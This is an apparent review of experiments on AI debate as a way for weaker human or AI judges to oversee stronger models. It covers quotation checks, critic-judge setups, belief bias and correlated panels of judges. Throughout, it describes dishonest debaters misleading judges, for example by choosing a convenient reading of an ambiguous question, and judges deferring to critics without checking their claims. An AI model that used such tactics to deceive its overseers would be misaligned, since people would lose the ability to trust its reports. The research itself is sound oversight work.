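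The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments added by comparing quotations and arguments with quotations alone. Michael and colleagues compared two opposed advisers with one adviser. Both of their formats included quotations and arguments, so their result can't show that the arguments helped. In Parrish's first experiment, writers arguing for opposite answers had chosen the quotations, so the judges who saw only quotations were in effect reading a debate made up entirely of evidence. This helped them by about four to ten percentage points. The studies are therefore compatible, because opponents may help a judge by choosing evidence even if their commentary adds little.

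### What a verified quotation adds

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, judged debates about a story it could not see. The debaters could use only quotations from the story, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the dishonest debater more persuasive. The authors still used both in their main experiments because this is more natural for human readers.

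Software marks a quotation as verified if exactly the same words appear in the story, and Kenton and colleagues told their judges not to trust unverified ones. Without such a system, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot, and the judge would have no way of finding out.

But the software checks only that the quoted words are in the text, not what they mean. One question in Parrish and colleagues' second study asks about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is that it must deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest writer added that bounty hunters typically make such demands. The honest side's counter-argument then left the judge little to reason about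 by quoting another line, in which the passengers learn that the masters "merely wish to question and examine" them.

The honest writer also claimed that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer can't prove this by quoting the story, but an opponent could disprove it with one quotation, so the judge has some reason to believe the claim if the opponent doesn't. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why their debaters needed less evidence than their consultants, who revealed 5.8% of the average story and still left judges less accurate. More text doesn't help the judge if a dishonest consultant leaves out the passage that matters.

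If we assume that a judge either catches the false claim or flips a coin, 84% accuracy corresponds to catching it 68% of the time. To catch it, the honest debater must find the right passage and the judge must understand what it means. The experiment doesn't separate the debater's success at search from the judge's understanding, so it provides little evidence about how well judges assess reasoning.

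### A judge who could read everything

If the judges received the whole story and had time to read it, their accuracy would rise to about 92%, because they can understand it. Debate saved them from having to read it, which would be valuable for a principal with thousands of pages of understandable records. Michael and colleagues see promise in using debate on much larger bodies of text.

Quotations help much less when the judge has a complete computer program but can't tell whether it works. A debater who quotes line 40 tells the judge nothing new, and the judge doesn't need software to confirm that the line is genuine. At best, the quotation shows the judge where to look. The judge still has to know what the line does, so any benefit has to come from the debater's explanation, and explanations added nothing measurable in Parrish's experiments. Those results don't settle whether explanations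 would help here, because the judges could follow the stories without help. Someone who can't follow a program has more to gain from a good explanation and is also easier to mislead with a bad one.

Other kinds of evidence could replace quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters run code when they argue about programs, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* suggests simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, a judge who knows the correct output can run the program and check. This turns part of the capability gap into an information gap. Running the program helps less with the claim that it never fails, because the judge has to rely on the opponent to find any counterexample, as with the missing bounty hunters.

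Some knowledge may have no short piece of evidence behind it. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, which may come from so many cases that the expert can't say what justifies it. They saw little sign of obfuscated arguments in their debates, but a few lines of a story could often settle their questions. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a late 2024 talk looking back on this work, describes reading comprehension as a proxy and warns that the human result comes from a single domain. By then, Google DeepMind had tried debate with weaker AI judges on exam questions that came with no text to quote, and found no benefit.

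## Does debate help a judge who has the facts but reasons less well?

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, the debaters can help only by reasoning better than the judge or by explaining what it overlooked. To test whether they do, Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine sets and made each question a choice between two answers. In three sets, only the debaters could read the article containing the answer. In the other six, the judge had the same material as the debaters, such as a school maths problem, a graduate-level science question or a college exam question with a picture.

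The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model from 2024. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a small open model called Gemma 7B.

### Better than consultancy, but not clearly better than nothing

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks when consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate did much less well against direct answering, where the judge answers alone. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, debate made Gemma 7B less accurate, as well as Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as capable as the debaters. GPT-3.5 gained a little, by a margin that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. For Gemini Pro 1.0, the difference was not statistically significant. With four judges, at least one result as strong as GPT-3.5's would occur by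 chance about one time in seven if the comparisons were independent, so this is weak evidence that debate helps at all.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges had too little practice. Developers train models mostly to answer questions and choose training methods by how well the models answer them, whereas judging a debate is an unfamiliar task.

The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. The researchers read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. Twelve were about chains of simple logic, such as using a list of made-up facts to work out whether a cat called Fae is herbivorous. In 11 of those, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. The other twelve came from a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater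 won by choosing the reading that suited its answer.

In the logic debates, an honest debater could find the flaw, state it and still lose. Telling judges to reason step by step before ruling didn't help and sometimes made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues guess that this instruction led weak judges to follow their own reasoning and ignore the debaters' better reasoning.

#### When the model chooses its side

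The comparison changes when the AI system argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent had to argue for the other answer, judges rejected the first debater much more often when it was wrong, but also somewhat more often when it was right. On the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, these effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same, but training on the verdicts from open debate would reward fewer wrong answers.

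For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused the debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose side matched the model's own answer. The arguments therefore come from a model that was told which side to defend, and a model that was free to choose might argue differently.

### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, the model that wrote the answer, so the models no longer have to defend positions they judge to be false. Their main baseline is open consultancy.

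They used 976 competitive-programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must produce the exact output grid for a new input. The proposer and critic were always the same model, and the judge was a weaker one from the same developer.

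| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
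| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Gains are measured in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and on wrong answers. Debate clearly helped in three pairings. In the other two, the experiment could have missed a benefit of three to five points, but not one as large as those in the first three.

The gain in the first row depends on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to construct its own check. When they removed these and two similar instructions, the judge's score rose by 8 points in consultancy but by only 1 in debate, so the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. They consider 7.3 the more dependable estimate, so they describe the gains as ranging from 7 to 16 points.

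The benefit of debate doesn't seem to come just from giving the judge more to read. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant made no significant difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered the Qwen3-4B judge's score by nearly 6 points.

#### Fewer wrong answers approved

Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Wrongly approved answers fell from 16.0% of all answers to 8.7% for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5. The judges rejected no more right answers under debate than under consultancy.

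These percentages understate the remaining problem because most answers were right. After a debate, Gemini 3 Flash still approved about 22% of the wrong answers, Qwen3.5-35B about 33% and Opus 4.5 about 47%.

Whether debate reduces wrong approvals also depends on the baseline. With Opus 4.5 as the judge, debate prevented many of the wrong approvals that consultancy caused, but the judge made even fewer when it saw only the answer, wrongly approving 16.0% of all answers. Without any argument, however, it also wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers. Hearing from the proposer or a critic nearly eliminated those rejections.

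One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, or report that no such tree exists. It reported failure only when $s$ was less than $n$ or above the maximum, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, reached when every other node is a child of the root. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no mistake and approved the program. After the critic brought up the lower bound, the judge derived it itself and tried an input that neither debater had mentioned, $n=3$ and $s=3$. The smallest total there is $3+1+1=5$, so no such tree exists, but the program would have reported success.

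### What separated success from failure

Elasky and colleagues infer that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it.

The table below gives each judge's macro-F1 scores. The last column gives the score the critic would get if its decision to agree or disagree counted as the verdict. It is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong decisions.

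| Judge | Answer only | With a consultant | With debate | Critic's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the first three rows, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge alone, and debate raised the judge's score to about the critic's. In the last two rows, the critic scored no higher than the judge alone, so the judge had nothing to gain from it.

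People often expect critics to help because models are better at checking answers than at producing them, but this doesn't explain why debate failed in two of the pairings. Every debater in the experiment, including those in the two failed pairings, was more accurate as a checker (76–91%) than as a solver (60–74%). That difference is easy to achieve, because a checker that approved every answer would already be right as often as the solver and would need to catch only a few errors to be more accurate.

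#### Checking or summarising

Elasky and colleagues had another AI model, Claude Opus, review samples of the transcripts to find out how the judges reached their verdicts. It recorded whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or testing a proposed rule against the examples. In full debates that ended in a correct verdict, it found such work in 98% of cases for Qwen3.5-35B, 91% for Gemini 3 Flash and 100% for Opus 4.5.

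The other two judges checked less when there was a critic. gpt-oss-20B's rate of checking was 82% with a consultant, 31% in full debates, and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 67%, 53% and 25%.

In one failure, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but got the program's output wrong. In a table of checks, the gpt-oss-20B judge wrote that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the criticism and approved the program with 99% confidence. It had the failing input, and tracing three lines of code would have confirmed the error.

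More checking isn't always better, because a judge can find a flaw that isn't there. In another debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected it for a bug that a line just above the supposed error prevented. The researchers tested the simpler prompt because of mistakes like this.

The reviews are less certain than the scores because no human had checked a sample of the AI reviewer's labels. Each rate also has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points, though that is too small to explain a fall from 82% to 16%. The gpt-oss-20B judge did far less of its own checking once it had a critic, yet its verdicts were about as good as before, so the fall is hard to interpret. The judge may have replaced its own work with the critic's, which was of similar quality.

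Five pairings are also too few to separate the two conditions. In both failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge stopped checking, so it is unclear whether either problem alone would make debate fail. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so some broader ability may explain both conditions. Elasky and colleagues present their account as a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law. They recommend that developers test the critic and judge on a sample of the intended task before relying on debate. The test requires some answers that the developers already know to be right or wrong.

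The results also depend on whether the answer key is correct. In an earlier experiment by the same group on another set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of wrong answers with debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers attribute this to faulty tasks. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In one, the description called for ten daily values from 1 to 10 January, but the tests accepted only nine, so a judge who approved a program that followed the description would be marked wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did set aside a dataset on which debate had done badly.

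### One critique or several rounds?

In each successful pairing, Elasky and colleagues also showed the judge only the answer and the critic's opening message, without the two later rounds of argument. The judge reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and its macro-F1 did not change significantly. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three.

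The later rounds sometimes changed the judge's verdict. They led the Qwen3-4B judge to change 104 rejections to approvals and only 28 approvals to rejections. Some of those changes were right and others wrong, and the overall error rate hardly changed.

A single critique also costs much less than a full debate. Not counting the cost of writing the answers, a full debate about a programming problem cost about 6 cents with the larger Qwen pairing, compared with 2 cents for one critique and a verdict. With the Gemini pairing, a debate cost 49 cents per puzzle, compared with 13 cents for a critique and verdict.

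This seems to contradict the theory, in which debaters need many rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. But the critic in this experiment had read the complete answer before the debate began, so its opening message was already a reply and could include an input that made the program fail, which is enough to prove a program wrong. More rounds might help when the dispute is over a long chain of reasoning, or when the debaters have learned how to use them. The experiment measured only verdicts by models that had no training in debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal did help a weakened judge during training.

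### Mathematics and a minimum capability

A month after the paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added more than 700 olympiad-style mathematics problems for three of the pairings. Debate beat consultancy for two of these pairings, bringing the total to five successes out of eight.

| Judge, mathematics | Answer only | With a consultant | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
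| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The new successes are less impressive when compared with the first column. All three judges did worse after hearing a consultant than after reading the answer alone, so debate had a lower score to beat. gpt-oss-20B did only about as well with debate as with the answer alone. Qwen3-4B did best with either the answer alone or just the critic's opening added, which gave the same score. Only Qwen3.5-35B clearly did better with debate than with the answer alone, by about five points.

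Mathematics is also an awkward test of criticism. In the first version of the post, Elasky and colleagues argued against using problems graded only on the final answer, because models often reached the right number through nonsensical steps. A critic who exposes a bad step may therefore persuade the judge to reject an answer that is marked correct in the answer key.

A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 favours debate by penalising a judge who usually agrees. Elasky and colleagues replied by publishing balanced accuracy, which isn't open to this objection. Debate raised it by 13 to 14 points in the three original successes and by about 6 in the two from mathematics, so the gains over consultancy appear to be real.

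The post emphasizes the judge's ability more than the paper does, and says that debate helps once a weak judge is above a capability threshold. This makes more sense as a threshold for checking an objection. It can't be a threshold for solving the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Even for checking an objection, the threshold must vary between subjects, because gpt-oss-20B did better with debate than with consultancy in mathematics but not in programming. The researchers also inferred the threshold from the pairings it is supposed to explain, so testing it would mean predicting the result for a new judge in advance.

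### Does a judge who can check the criticism still need help?

Debate can help such a judge because checking an objection is often much easier than thinking of it. The judge of the tree-building program could easily add three numbers once it had a specific case to examine. Similarly, someone who could never work out a puzzle's rule may still see that a proposed rule contradicts one of the examples.

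But a judge can also be too strong to benefit from debate, as well as too weak. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that was already debating, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better without a critic, scoring 0.80 from the answer alone compared with the smaller judge's 0.66, and was no worse at judging debates. With the simpler prompt as well, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

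Kenton's results show a similar pattern. Debate made the weakest judge and the one equal to the debaters less accurate, while a judge in between gained slightly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* takes these results as a sign that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. It offers this reading tentatively, because its own experiments didn't vary the gap.

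Within the useful range, the judge may add less than the checking rates suggest. A developer who ignored the Qwen3.5-35B judge and took the critic's word would have been right 89.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the judge after a full debate. For the Gemini pairing the figures are 90.9% and 91.7%, and for the Opus pairing 78.1% and 80.7%. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of answers of a given kind that it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics presumably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of that difference. Even so, *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges that the judge is probably mostly "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite being instructed to verify.

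Deferring to a good critic is harmless if the critic is trying to be right, as it was here, but the reason for having a judge is that the critic may not be. A commenter objected that the design is a grader with extra steps rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial. Their results show that a weaker model can use honest, fallible criticism, but not that it could resist a critic with something to gain from misleading it.

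Even honest critics sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist, and they did so more often where the judge would find the error harder to catch. They objected to a right answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming problems but in under 2% of puzzles. A judge can check a claim about a puzzle's rule against several worked examples, but a false account of what a program does can sound convincing to a judge that isn't running it. In one case, a critic left out a step while tracing a correct program. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

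Being able to check objections doesn't help a judge when the critic raises none. Critics agreed with a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases, leaving the judge no claim to test. Judges who followed good critics wrongly approved answers about as often as the critics did. The rate was 8.3% for both in the Gemini pairing, and 18.5% for the judge and 20.2% for the critic in the Opus pairing. To do better, the judge would have to find the flaw without help. A critic from a different developer might notice other flaws, since models from one family may miss the same ones, but these experiments only paired models within a family.

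## How do prior beliefs affect verdicts, and do panels of judges do better?

Judges usually have some opinion about a question before they read a debate, even when they know little about the subject. These opinions can cause the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues. To measure this bias, experimenters have to record what judges believe beforehand and include enough judges whose beliefs are wrong.

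### Ten unfamiliar topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror-image molecules, 3D-printed organs and exascale computers. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten matching pairs of specific true and false statements. On supersonic aircraft, the false general belief is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. In one matching pair, about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the US banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

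Participants chose a general belief and a specific statement, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and answered again. Each person judged only one question. Another group questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
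|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 | 70 |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet confidence rose more than after a debate.

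An accuracy of 57.6% is still far from reliable. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this result alone is not clearly better than guessing. If judges guess at random whenever they fail to catch the false claim, 57.6% accuracy means they catch it only 15% of the time. People who began with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right.

The gain of 16 points may also overstate how much the debates helped, because this group started unusually low. If many people were guessing, an unlucky group would tend to do better the second time even if it had learned nothing. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. They started at 52.0% and 50.5%, and reached 63.0% and 54.3% after the debate. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, and the final figure is clearly above chance.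 So the debates probably helped, but people were still wrong about two times in five.

The advantage over consultancy is less certain, because the two final accuracies in the table differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. The researchers also had 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answer a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that corrections may carry over to related questions, but this was not significantly better than chance.

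No domain experts checked the statements, and the questions were about simple facts rather than long chains of reasoning. The rules also made lying harder, because each debater had to argue from the general belief that matched its statement. In the debate about US policy, the dishonest debater had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed, while its opponent pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976. A debater free to choose its lie could have accepted that Concorde flew and disputed something less famous. On the other hand, participants had no verified quotations and were not allowed to look anything up, so they had little besides general knowledge to check either side against.

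### Claims people already argue about

People may hold on to their beliefs more firmly when the subject is controversial. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 with sceptical views as judges. The AI systems were copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and could cite reference sources. Judges could question them over three rounds.

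| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

There were 448 sessions of each kind. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate, so debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for the mainstream group (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). Rahman and colleagues emphasise this difference, but it is not evidence that debate itself works better for people with mainstream views.

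Consultants often changed the minds of judges who disagreed with them, and did so more often when arguing for the right answer. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 75% of the time, while those who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time. In debates, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancies.

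Debate was less likely to change the minds of people who were confident beforehand. It corrected 62% of wrong answers from people whose initial confidence was below 40, 50% from those between 40 and 70, and 33% from those above 70. In the experiment on scientific topics, judges who were less confident beforehand also gained more, by about four points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

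### Knowing the AI system's answer first

Judges may also form a belief about a question because they know an AI system's answer. Recchia and colleagues also tested this in the two experiments in which they compared people's judgments with always accepting a model's answer, though neither experiment was a full debate. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, and always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%.

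In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to a model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. But they moved less towards the model's answer, and they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that an opposing argument helps judges most when the model has chosen the wrong side.

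The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose during the research even when the answers were wrong, though by less. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received an AI-written list of things to look up. Some participants could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

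Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. An answer can contain many true claims and still reach the wrong conclusion, so checking the claims that are easiest to look up may only make the answer more convincing. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but ten people are too few to show that people do better without the AI system's answer.

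Judges who know which side of a debate the model would normally take, as they do when a critic responds to a proposed answer, may also give that side the benefit of the doubt before reading the criticism. In the published version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results cover only simple forms of assistance and show little about how well more elaborate methods could work.

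### What AI judges already know

The experiment on scientific topics also tested AI models as judges, but most had probably learned the facts in training. Judging alone, they were far more accurate than people, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
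| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. People gained more from the debates than the models did, but the five larger models were still right much more often. Someone who only wanted answers to these questions would have done better to ask Gemini 3 Flash than to have a person judge a debate.

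The three small models at the bottom of the table tended to favour whichever argument they read first. Llama chose the right statement 83.3% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The researchers presented every debate in both orders, so the losses in the table come largely from the less favourable order. Nobody can tell whether such a judge follows the arguments until its position bias is corrected.

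The researchers instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate strengthened whichever belief the judge had been given. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised the accuracy of misinformed judges from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the researchers told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its wrong answer may have been obeying the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate. These results are therefore weak evidence about how AI judges handle beliefs they picked up in training.

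Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the beliefs and demographic details of their human participants. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the assigned details, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o judges with no assigned identity. The judges with assigned beliefs about scientific topics did no better than people. The researchers suggest the two results may differ because the instructions overrode the models' existing knowledge to different degrees.

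### Panels of people

If judges make different mistakes, a group of them should be more reliable than one. Suppose each of three judges is right with probability $p$ and they err independently. A majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

For judges who are right 58.6% of the time, this is about 63%. Under the same assumptions, a panel would need roughly 55 members to be right 90% of the time.

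*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested voting by forming 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate. The members never met. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of groups, close to what the formula gives for independent judges. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised this to 65.3%, the best result for people in the experiment, but that is only two more groups out of 72.

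Average accuracy conceals how poorly majority voting works when most judges share a misconception. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time when most members of a group had begun with the right general belief, but only 41.7% of the time when most had begun with the wrong one. If each judge has less than an even chance of being right about a question, adding judges makes the verdict worse. For example, if independent judges are each right 44% of the time, the majority is right about 42% of the time with three judges and only about 20% of the time with 55.

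Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, one person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

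### Panels of AI models

For the AI panels, the researchers gave some judges the true general belief and the others the false one, with one group larger by a single judge. Each debate went to one panel with a well-informed majority and another with a misinformed majority, so average accuracy started near 50%. The results therefore allow a comparison of ways to combine verdicts, but they can't show how accurate an ordinary AI panel would be.

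| Panel | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 judges drawn from several models | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 judges drawn from several models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Only the gain in the last row was statistically significant. Voting without discussion gave 53.8% accuracy with three copies of Claude and 56.3% with seven, which was not a significant difference. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

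Much of the change in judges' answers came from conformity. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the rules required a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time and majority judges 5%. A judge who was right but outnumbered would therefore often give in, however good or bad the majority's reasons were.

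In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, and the researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels. But the difference was not statistically significant, and it may only mean that judges with the false belief followed their instructions more closely. The pattern reversed in mixed panels. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28%. The judges in mixed panels also had varied demographic identities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from that of the identities. It also didn't test simple voting by mixed panels.

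### Why more judges add so little

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so using several as a panel adds little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this by sampling the same model repeatedly on a test designed to mislead AI judges. An error correlation of 0 means that the votes' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the votes are always right or wrong together. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. Juries of one, three and five copies of the smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%.

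Yang and colleagues predict a jury's accuracy by letting the chance of a right vote vary from question to question. Each question has its own chance $q$, which follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average of $q$ is the single judge's accuracy $p$, and the error correlation $\rho$ determines how far $q$ spreads around it. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 on almost every question, so the model nearly always gives the same verdict when asked again. For three votes, the gain in accuracy over a single judge works out as

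$$p(1-p)(2p-1)\times\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}.$$

Without correlation, a majority vote of three judges who are each right 70% of the time would be right 78.4% of the time. At a correlation of 0.68, that would fall to 70.5%, and at 0.95 the gain over a single judge would be about a hundredth of a percentage point. On the misleading test, predictions that allowed for correlation were typically within one percentage point of the juries' actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were off by about eight points.

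Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put together a panel of nine models from seven families. They judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it, or which of two explanations is more plausible. On the first of three datasets, the average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

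$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2.$$

A panel can't be worth more than $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, independent votes, however many judges $k$ it has, if new members are as correlated as the existing ones. Across the three datasets, the panel was worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. Its accuracy was 8 to 22 points below what independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached. On one dataset it scored 77.7%, while its best member alone scored 84.2%. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the votes, including some that used the correct answers, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

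The human annotators on the same datasets were more independent, with equivalent figures between 4.0 and 5.8. This fits the better results from human voting, although none of these jury measurements involved debates. Kohli also counted an answer as correct if most of 100 annotators chose it, and deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most people didn't choose.

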